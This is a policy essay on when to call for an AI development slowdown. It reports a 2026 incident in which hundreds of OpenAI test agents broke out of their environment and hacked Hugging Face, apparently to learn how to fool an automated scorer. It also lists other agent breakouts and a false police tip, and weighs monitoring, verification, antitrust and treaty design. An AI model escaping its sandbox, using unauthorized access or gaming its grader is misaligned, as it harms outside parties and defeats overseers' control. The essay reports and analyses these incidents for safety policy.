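The answers help an advocate decide how far to change p, the estimated chance that the danger is real and near. Suppose p was 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, and the incident was three times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The odds become 3 to 9, so p rises to 25 percent. In the earlier example, p had to reach 33 percent to justify demanding something that would do 50 units of harm if it proved unnecessary. For p to rise that far, the incident would have to be 4.5 times as likely. If a badly built test laboratory fully explains the incident, it was about equally likely either way, and p should stay at 10 percent.

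### What the July attack did, and who checked

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack when hundreds of them got out of a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, trying to cheat on the test.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did little damage. According to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Hugging Face said the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, but it found no sign of changes to its public models. In its first statement on the attack (2026), OpenAI said its agents had also used accounts on four other services.

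OpenAI's slowness to recognize the problem was more worrying. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company didn't learn its agents had breached Hugging Face until about a week afterward. Some of its staff had seen warning signs in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp their significance.

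Outsiders have investigated, within limits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They took no payment from OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of what agents had done and how they had reasoned. Their report changed the story in two ways:

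- About 700 agents had joined the attack. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts this with an earlier belief that there had been one or two.
- Early accounts said the agents wanted to steal the test's answers. In fact they had already found a way to produce answers, and mainly wanted to learn how to fool the automated scorer.

An advocate who waited five weeks for the report would therefore have had a more accurate and in some ways more alarming account. But the investigation covered only 7 to 13 July and did not assess the extent of the security breach or OpenAI's planned repairs (Greenblatt, 2026). Outsiders must rely mostly on what OpenAI says to judge whether those repairs will work.

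### Whether it was one company's security failure

Some experts objected to headlines that called the agents "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the AI had done what OpenAI asked, but by cheating. An expert quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) blamed the people who had switched off safeguards for the test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety-testing company Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended. He said that the agents need not have had malicious goals, but that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task.

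The agents' own records support Hobbhahn. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and might be outside its task. Other agents refused to take part. Greenblatt and his colleagues rarely found agents trying to deceive people, though, so the attack went against OpenAI's intentions but wasn't a rebellion against its staff.

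There is a good case that the main problem was poor security. In The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, security researchers describe the attack as noisy and its techniques as old. One of them, Kyle Ryan, called it "more of a defensive failure than exceptionally good offense". The security company Bitdefender also faulted OpenAI for not isolating its test system. OpenAI reports that, in a later test, the setup it uses for ChatGPT made a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure, and that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. If these measures work that well, companies should be able to prevent similar attacks by applying them everywhere, without slowing down.

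Amodei accepts that the damage was minimal, but thinks a more capable swarm with the same misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. He fears that an attack on the whole internet could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss the attack as one company's failure, and wants every frontier developer to act as if it had happened to them.

Both views can be partly right, since OpenAI's security was poor and its agents still chose to exploit it. But they lead to different predictions. If what happened in July was one company's lapse, repairs should end the problem at OpenAI, and other companies should have few incidents.

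Events since July fit Amodei's view better. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies in which agents acted against what people intended. In September, Anthropic disclosed its fourth case of a model reaching outside systems during a security test. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists some stranger incidents, including ones in which Anthropic agents tried to apply for visas on a government website and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. OpenAI also paused training again in September after an agent broke out, so its summer repairs had not ended the danger.

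None of this proves that a catastrophe is close. Most of the other incidents were minor, and companies may have found more of them because they started looking harder. Amodei warned that a swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. That window ends in September 2027, so advocates who repeat the warning risk looking wrong if no takeover has happened by then.

Every question about the July attack therefore has a clear answer except whether a simple repair would be enough. In August, that justified demanding compulsory monitoring, incident reports and independent investigations, which would do little harm if the danger proved remote. Before demanding a halt, an advocate who started with a 10 percent probability that the world was dangerous would have needed to think the attack 4.5 times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one. That was hard to justify because poor security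 was a plausible explanation for the attack. The later incidents make that explanation less convincing, which strengthens the argument for a slowdown.

### What companies and governments did next

The attack changed OpenAI's behaviour. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced the company to pause training. In late August OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold. But it cited its next model's abilities as a separate reason for tighter safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that Altman also spent part of late July in Washington pushing for a speedy rollout of OpenAI's latest model.

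It is harder to say which calls for a slowdown the attack caused. The employees' statement appeared about a week after OpenAI's admission, but its stated concern was the automation of AI research, and The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* describes it as building on Anthropic's June call. The attack probably brought the statement more attention, and perhaps more signatures. Amodei's September essay is more clearly linked to the attack, which he gave as one of his two reasons, though he listed faster AI progress first.

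Lawmakers in Washington responded within two days. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced a bill from one Democrat and one Republican that would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. The sponsors cited the attack, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. They had probably been working on the idea already, given how quickly the bill appeared.

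The table compares that bill with later official measures described by Lau and colleagues and in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Measure | Connection to the July attack | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (July) | Sponsors cited it | Not law |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405, on independent AI evaluators and auditors (September) | None stated | Law |
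| Federal practices for handling incidents during training and testing (October) | They cover the same kind of incident | Voluntary |
| SAFE AI Act, which could limit how fast capabilities grow (December) | It would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models | Discussion draft |

The only binding laws in the table are California's, and neither slows development. A kill switch wouldn't slow development either, because it is meant to stop a system that has already become dangerous.

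Congress had little time to act before the November elections. In mid-September, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Senator John Kennedy planned to seek quick approval for a kill switch that companies would control, because he thought anything larger "would be impossible" before the elections. Republican senators blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The White House chose a voluntary accord with the companies instead.

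The elections improved the prospects for legislation. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that any bill must survive a presidential veto, and the Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override one. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and a capability that doubles every eight months would grow almost fivefold in that time.

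A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would let the government ask a court to block a model only if the model was likely to soon cause a disaster that would kill or badly injure over 50 people or cost $1 billion. The July attack did far less harm than that. Officials would have had to persuade a judge that the next attack would be far worse, which is the point people disagree about. Anthropic later said it would reconsider the thresholds.

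### Why the November outages were not a trigger

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Many people wondered whether AI was responsible. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had found no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said AI had not caused its own.

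These outages disrupted far more people's lives than the July attack, but they are much weaker grounds for a call because AI did not cause them. An advocate who had blamed AI on the day of the grounding would have raised a false alarm that critics would have remembered.

The connection to AI was indirect. AI has been finding security flaws faster than before, and organisations that rush to fix them sometimes break something. The US director of national intelligence gave this as the reason for the National Security Agency's outage. That is a good reason to coordinate the release of newly found flaws and give engineers time to test repairs, but it isn't evidence about whether AI systems will act against their developers' intentions.

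### Policy windows and focusing events

Political scientists have studied why some incidents lead to new laws and others don't. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon described how the problems officials notice, the solutions specialists have prepared, and the political mood develop mostly separately. A *policy window* opens when a crisis or an election lets someone join all three. It usually closes quickly, so a person with a finished proposal has a large advantage over someone who starts writing one after the crisis.

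Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines *focusing events* as crises that are sudden and fairly rare, do harm or suggest that worse could follow, and affect a particular place or group. The public and policymakers learn of them at about the same time. Groups that want change use such an event to recruit supporters, while groups that prefer the status quo try to downplay it.

The July attack fits most of this description, but its victim was unusual. People harmed by a disaster often campaign for tighter rules. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, instead argued for open AI models without restrictions, because commercial models had refused to help his staff study the attack (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*). Hobbhahn thought OpenAI was lucky that its agents had hit another AI company and not ordinary people.

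Kahn and Forlini add that some experts had expected governments to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI". On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation, and most later studies found no effect on local people's health. Even so, President Carter appointed a commission within weeks, regulators stopped licensing new reactors for about a year, and the industry founded an institute to inspect its own plants.

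An accident that did little physical harm can therefore lead to a pause. But the United States already had a nuclear regulator that could withhold licences, and AI has no such regulator. People also overstate the accident's effect, since rising costs and slower growth in demand for electricity had nearly ended orders for new American reactors before 1979.

In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators had made a similar mistake. That reactor was running at 9 percent of full power and escaped damage, while the one at Three Mile Island was at 97 percent. Carter's commission found in *The Need for Change* (1979) that engineers had written warnings about the Ohio incident, but the Pennsylvania operators never received them. The same fault did far more damage in a reactor running at higher power, which is close to Amodei's argument about July. The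 failure to pass on the warnings also supports METR's proposal that AI companies log their incidents and let outsiders investigate the worst.

### Whether warning shots will come, and whether they persuade

In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) advise against relying on a frightening but limited disaster to win the support for a slowdown that arguments have not, as some people in AI safety expect it to. They argue that a superintelligence would leave no chance to recover, so any warning shot would have to come from a weaker system. They doubt that a clear warning will come, because an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. People might also get used to the signs, because each escape attempt would be a little more competent than the last and none would seem like news.

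Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist killed many people with a weapon that AI helped design, companies might argue that they needed to build better AI quickly to defend against the next one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to COVID. They expected the mere possibility that a laboratory leak caused the pandemic to be enough for governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Instead, the research largely continued and became a more partisan subject.

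The reaction to the July attack gives them some support. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said the attack showed that Europe must move faster toward self-sufficiency in AI. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University wanted the US to support open models that could compete with China's, because Hugging Face had needed a Chinese model to study the attack. Their concerns were reasonable, but their remedies would probably speed up development. By September, President Trump was calling AI safety warnings a "hoax", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

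But the attack did help to convince Amodei, and it shook Altman, whom Axios describes as a leading proponent of faster AI development. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, suggested to Kahn and Forlini that one incident might not lead to regulation, but several close together could. He counted Mythos, the model that Anthropic had withheld in April, as an earlier incident. His suggestion is closer to what happened in 2026 than either a single awakening or the collective shrug that Yudkowsky and Soares described in 2025.

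Yudkowsky and Soares think a warning shot could help if people had prepared for it. Their example is the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. Similarly, a disaster caused by a fairly weak AI could lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in government already had a plan for one. It could just as easily lead to a faster race if the only plans ready were plans for racing.

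## Testing whether a slowdown could be carried out

A model could meet an advocate's condition for calling for a slowdown when rivals refuse to stop and nobody can check who is still training. Before relying on a slowdown, an advocate should ask who would have to take part, whether they could legally agree to it, whether anyone could check that they complied, whether rivals abroad would join, and whether a government would enforce it.

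### Who would have to take part

The usual argument against stopping alone is that a less careful company would take the lead. Suppose the leading company is two months ahead of its nearest rival and stops for six months. The frontier stands still for two months, until the rival catches up and starts to advance it. A pause by one company delays the frontier by the length of the pause or by the company's lead, whichever is shorter. If the company was not in the lead, its pause doesn't delay the frontier at all.

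A dispute in early 2026 showed how quickly a rival can step in. Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the department cut its use of Claude. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* (2026). The dispute was about a contract, not the pace of research, and OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's safety concerns.

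The argument's weakness is that every company can use it, including the careless ones. In the legal analysis *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Nicholas Felstead notes that each company may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going, but they can't all be right. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports a blunter complaint about the employees' letter in July, that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could in theory stop itself. The arithmetic also depends on rivals keeping up their pace, but they learn from the leader's published methods and released models, so they might slow down a little too.

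Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in pre-training its next model is a small, real example of a slowdown. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, an equally advanced rival that kept going would increase the length of tasks its AI can complete by about 27 percent in six weeks. Anthropic probably lost less ground than that, because a company that delays pre-training can still improve its existing models in other ways. The delay suggests that a leading company can spare six weeks, but it is weak evidence about whether one could spare a year.

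Axios described the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Companies would then have little reason to keep a promise to slow down unless there were a penalty for breaking it. But Anthropic says it would expect to slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same. If every company would do likewise, they are in an assurance game, where each races only because it doubts the others. Reliable inspections might then be almost enough to make a slowdown hold.

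Amodei doesn't seem to count on voluntary compliance. Ya Libnan quotes him as writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, likewise sees "no path forward without regulation". Mark Zuckerberg opposes a slowdown, so a purely voluntary one would give Meta time to catch up.

### Whether companies could lawfully agree

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause as an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be promising not to develop or release products.

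Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a safety argument about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

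The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, one model's failed test leads several developers to stop. A company that stops by its own choice faces little risk because it has agreed to nothing. A formal pact carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still halt another's work. Commitments, inspections and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove an illegal agreement.

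The first lawsuit came six days after Amodei's September essay. Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok sued the companies that make them: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI. As Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they claim the companies struck a deal largely on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly backed the essay. They say a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

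The suit looks weak, because public praise for an essay is poor evidence of a contract, and US courts usually require more than similar statements from rivals. No ruling had been reported by early December. Even so, the companies were sued after doing very little.

Amodei anticipated this problem in his essay and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. Both may be right, since companies can probably compare safety tests without much legal risk but can't safely agree on how fast to advance. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller also argues that existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

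The companies' request for an antitrust exemption has met opposition in Washington. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that want regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration has called the request "moat-digging", a way to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Some critics of big business agree, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". But the idea has had some support in Congress. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured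 a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to antitrust experts. *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that almost none wanted Congress to write a special antitrust exemption. The most common answer was that existing law was adequate but guidance would help. One expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that shut out competition.

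Several suggested a *business review letter*, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a plan. The letter would reassure companies about federal prosecutors, but it doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented the September lawsuit. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that orders every frontier developer to stop at a stated threshold, because a company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with its competitors. He also thinks this is the least likely solution in the near term.

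### What inspectors could check

In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* noted that companies had no way to confirm that their rivals had stopped. Researchers have been working for several years on verification, meaning ways to check that those who agreed to slow down are doing so. Most of their proposals start with chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make.

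*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) compares ten ways to check compliance. A government can use some without the other side's permission, including satellite images, data on electricity use, customs records and whistleblowers' reports. Inspecting data centres and chip factories requires the other side's consent. Chips that report their own location or activity would need new rules for hardware.

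These methods are good at finding large data centres and much worse at showing what the chips inside are doing. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to find out:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a record of the model it is working on.
2. The developer keeps enough information about its training runs to account for those records.
3. Inspectors examine a sample of chips and check that the records match what the developer declared.
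4. Governments track chip sales, so that nobody can build up a hidden stock.

The most detailed review, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, found that countries could eventually rely on six largely independent layers of checks. These include security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. If one layer failed, another might still catch a violation. But many of the devices don't exist yet or haven't been tested against serious attempts to defeat them, so they aren't ready for governments to use.

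The review covers work that uses thousands of high-end chips, but better training methods may bring dangerous work below that scale. The computing needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling as researchers find more efficient methods, while a limit on computing power relies on that amount staying fixed. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations to train today. Training it in 100 days on H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would take about 29,000 chips at a realistic speed of 4 × 10^14 operations a second each. The table shows how many chips it would take to train the same model later.

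| Years from now | If the computing needed falls threefold a year | If it falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 chips | 29,000 chips |
| 1 | 9,600 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 800 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 130 |

The 29,000 chips would draw roughly 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide. Eight hundred chips would draw about one megawatt and could fit in an ordinary commercial building. This is already a practical problem. Kaplan wrote in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

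Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but they would have to watch many more people. The treaty proposed by Scher, Abecassis and Barnett would cover clusters equivalent to more than 16 H100s and restrict research into more efficient training. This approach deals with the problem directly, but it makes Hodak's objection about surveillance much harder to dismiss.

Other kinds of slowdown are hard to check from outside at any scale. If companies promise to wait 60 days before using a new model in their research, satellites and electricity bills can't show whether they kept the promise. Reinforcement learning is also difficult to tell apart from serving customers, because in both cases the chips spend much of their time running a model to produce answers.

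Amodei's embedded evaluators could see much more because they would work inside the company, with offices, access badges and company laptops. They could read training plans and see how staff use unreleased models, which makes them the best available check on a promise to wait. ABC News reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to letting them in, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with some by November. But they can't inspect companies that refuse them, and China is unlikely to trust evaluators invited in by an American company.

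### Whether rivals abroad would join

In September 2026, during a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. If a swarm of agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, American officials could use it to explain that the attack was an accident before China retaliated. The hotline would be a first step, but it wouldn't limit what either country builds, and neither has agreed to slow down.

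Cold War agreements offer some encouragement. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August. They left out underground tests, largely because they could not agree on inspections. Negotiators on AI could similarly begin with the largest data centres, which are easiest to check, and leave smaller ones for later.

Getting companies and countries to slow down AI could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War arms treaties, according to an expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026). One likely reason is that a nuclear test in the atmosphere is easy to detect from a distance and can't be passed off as civilian activity. A data centre training a dangerous model may be hard to distinguish from one doing civilian work, such as recommending films.

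Amodei wants the United States to seek China's cooperation without relaxing *export controls*, which limit China's access to advanced chips. These aims are in tension. Export controls may give American companies a large enough lead to slow down without losing it, but they also give Chinese leaders a reason to suspect that a joint slowdown is another way of keeping China behind. China might welcome an American slowdown but refuse to join it.

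The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact based on the single principle that humans must always control AI. Hassabis endorsed the idea on 30 November and said he looked forward to working with governments to get the balance right. A government can accept that principle without stopping any AI work. To slow AI development, a pact would need to name the work that must stop and let inspectors check that it has stopped.

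A slowdown is harder to carry out when models have downloadable weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model, modify it and remove its safeguards. A developer can shut down its own service, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. A slowdown therefore has to begin before a dangerous model's weights are public.

The best downloadable models have usually been some months behind the best closed ones. A pause that covered only closed models would therefore have the same problem as a pause by one company, because developers outside it could catch up. If the gap were six months, developers of downloadable models would match the paused models in about six months, unless they depended on the closed companies' progress or joined the pause themselves.

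### Whether a government would enforce it

In July, experts told Fortune (2026) that the companies wanted government-backed guidance to verify a slowdown and hold all of them to the same rules at the same time. In September, they got the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's new official term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia.

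Companies that sign the accord agree to monitor their own models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and make a board committee responsible for fixing what goes wrong. They also agree to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

These are useful to have in place before a slowdown. An auditor who already knows a company's systems could begin checking a pause much sooner than a newcomer. The accord also got Zuckerberg to sign the same safety document as Amodei. But it creates no legal duties, and none of the four layers requires a company to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

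The government has more influence than the accord suggests. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both got officials' approval before widely releasing their latest models that summer, which would have been unthinkable a few months earlier. A government that can informally delay a release could probably press a few companies to delay a training run too. But officials would have to want to, and Trump has said that strong regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He could also veto most of what the new Congress passes.

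Besides enforcing a slowdown, an American law would require unwilling companies to take part, remove most of the antitrust problem and give inspectors a right of entry. Three of the other tests therefore depend partly on this one. An American law would not bind China, but with one in place, American diplomats could at least offer to match a Chinese commitment.

### Waiting for a slowdown to become possible

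If advocates wait until a slowdown is feasible before calling for one, they may wait longer, because feasibility depends partly on their advocacy. Legislators rarely write laws that nobody is asking for, and engineers have less reason to build inspection devices that no government plans to use.

The earlier example shows how this can trap people. There, a 10 percent chance that anyone would act raised the probability of danger needed to justify the less harmful call from 5 to 33 percent. Suppose ten advocates each put the danger at 20 percent. Each is right to stay silent given the current chance of action, but their combined silence keeps that chance low. If all ten spoke together and raised it to 40 percent, the threshold would fall to 11 percent and every one of them would be right to speak.

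Calling for a measure can make it more feasible, as happened with embedded evaluators. Amodei proposed them for the whole industry on 12 September, OpenAI joined Anthropic in committing to them within days, and by the end of the month the White House accord advocated something similar. But advocacy can also harden opposition, particularly when the people asking stand to gain. Companies repeatedly asked for the antitrust waiver, and by the autumn their requests had led to a lawsuit and hostility from several officials.

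Some obstacles also don't depend much on public opinion. Even if many people demand a slowdown, 800 chips will still be hard to find, and a monitoring device will still need testing. Engineers need time for that work, so advocates have good reason to ask for it years before they expect to use the results. Politicians' unwillingness gives advocates much less reason to stay silent, since a call for a slowdown is meant in large part to persuade politicians.

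Advocates who call for a slowdown before it is feasible should still admit what is missing. If they promised that governments could stop AI development next month and this proved false, they would lose as much trust as they would from any other failed forecast. The table shows where a joint slowdown by the leading American and Chinese developers stood on each test in early December 2026. A smaller slowdown, such as a delay by one American company, would pass more of the tests but achieve less.

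| Test | Rating | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Would the necessary companies take part? | Partly met | The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind support a slower pace. Meta's chief executive opposes a coordinated slowdown, and no Chinese developer has committed to one. |
| Could they lawfully agree? | Unmet | A company may slow down alone, but a joint pact risks breaking US antitrust law. Congress has not passed an exemption or a law requiring a slowdown. |
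| Could anyone check compliance? | Partly met | Governments can find large data centres, and evaluators have begun work inside Anthropic. Small training runs are hard to detect, and many of the proposed monitoring devices are unbuilt or untested. |
| Would rivals abroad join? | Unmet | The US and China have taken steps toward an incident hotline, and Britain has called for a pact, but neither the US nor China has agreed to limit development. |
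| Would a government enforce it? | Unmet | US officials have influenced some releases informally. The White House accord is voluntary, and the president opposes a slowdown. |

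## Writing the call, its conditions and its end

The wording of a call for a slowdown determines whether anyone can later tell if the advocate was right, and whether a government that agreed would know what to do.

### Six things to state

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Those questions cover how a pause starts and ends. A call should also describe the pause itself, so a complete one answers six questions:

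1. What has to stop, and what may continue?
2. What sets the pause off?
3. Who decides whether that has happened?
4. How long does the pause last?
5. What is the time for?
6. What must developers show before they restart? This is the *resumption condition*.

Anthropic's delay to its own next model answers some of these. According to the announcement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), pre-training stops from November to January while Anthropic improves the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic delayed because it had decided that its next generation of models needed a higher standard than it could then meet, not because of an incident. But the announcement contains no test for that standard, and Anthropic judges its own progress, so outsiders may be able to find out when training restarts but not whether the delay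 achieved its purpose.

### What four existing texts leave open

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked the US government only for help building the tools to slow AI later. According to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

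Amodei's plans are more detailed. In September Amodei proposed three steps: embedded evaluators, agreement among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and pace, and coordination with authoritarian governments. In November he added five principles for a US law, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out:

- Developers assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
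- Government agencies, or testers they license, test every frontier model. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
- Embedded evaluators get roughly the access an employee has.
- A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
- The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The table compares these texts with PauseAI's proposal and the treaty drafted at MIRI by Scher and colleagues.

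| | PauseAI | Employees' statement | Amodei's steps and principles | MIRI treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training of the most powerful general AI systems | Nothing yet | Nothing automatically, but progress slows and the government can block dangerous models | Training runs above 10^24 operations, and research that leads toward superintelligence |
| Trigger | None needed, as the pause starts now | Undefined | None for the limit on pace. "Unacceptable risk" for a block | None needed, as limits start with the treaty |
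| Who decides | An international AI safety agency | Undefined | The government, through a set administrative process | A council led by the US and China |
| How long | Undefined | Undefined | 60 to 90 days for each waiting period, otherwise undefined | As long as necessary, possibly decades |
| What the time is for | Letting legislation catch up | Security, oversight and dealing with new risks | Alignment research and public debate | Solving alignment, and problems such as misuse and unemployment |
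| What ends it | Binding international safety standards | Undefined | Undefined | Possible conditions, with details left open |

Failing to name a trigger is a flaw only in a call for a later pause. PauseAI and MIRI want a pause to start immediately, so the weak point in their calls is how the pause would end.

In October 2024, PauseAI wanted a pause to last until people know how to build powerful AI safely and keep it under democratic control. By March 2026, it was asking for a pause until binding international safety standards are in place (PauseAI, 2026). Governments could adopt standards before anyone knows how to make AI safe, or researchers could solve the technical problem before governments agree on standards. A campaigner who uses both versions should say which one would be enough to end the pause.

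The group's 2024 text also shows how quickly a precise limit can go out of date. It would have barred training models more powerful than GPT-4 unless their safety could be guaranteed. Four months later PauseAI had replaced GPT-4 with "the most powerful general AI systems", a limit that won't go out of date but is harder to check.

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the limits they propose, including a multi-year record of solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to develop AI. Someone would have to decide when a consensus exists, and that could be as hard as agreeing on the treaty. Under their proposal, the US and China would lead the council that makes such decisions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a similar text published alongside Yudkowsky and Soares's book, would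 give the council 15 members with one vote each. The US and China could then be outvoted on most matters, which might make them less willing to join.

Amodei leaves both "unacceptable risk" and the permitted rate of progress undefined. When a trigger is vague, having a good judge decide whether it has been met can partly make up for that. *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a proposed treaty that would let a network of government AI safety institutes pause development if they found the risks unacceptable. This removes the need to agree on a number in advance, but it requires everyone to trust the institutes.

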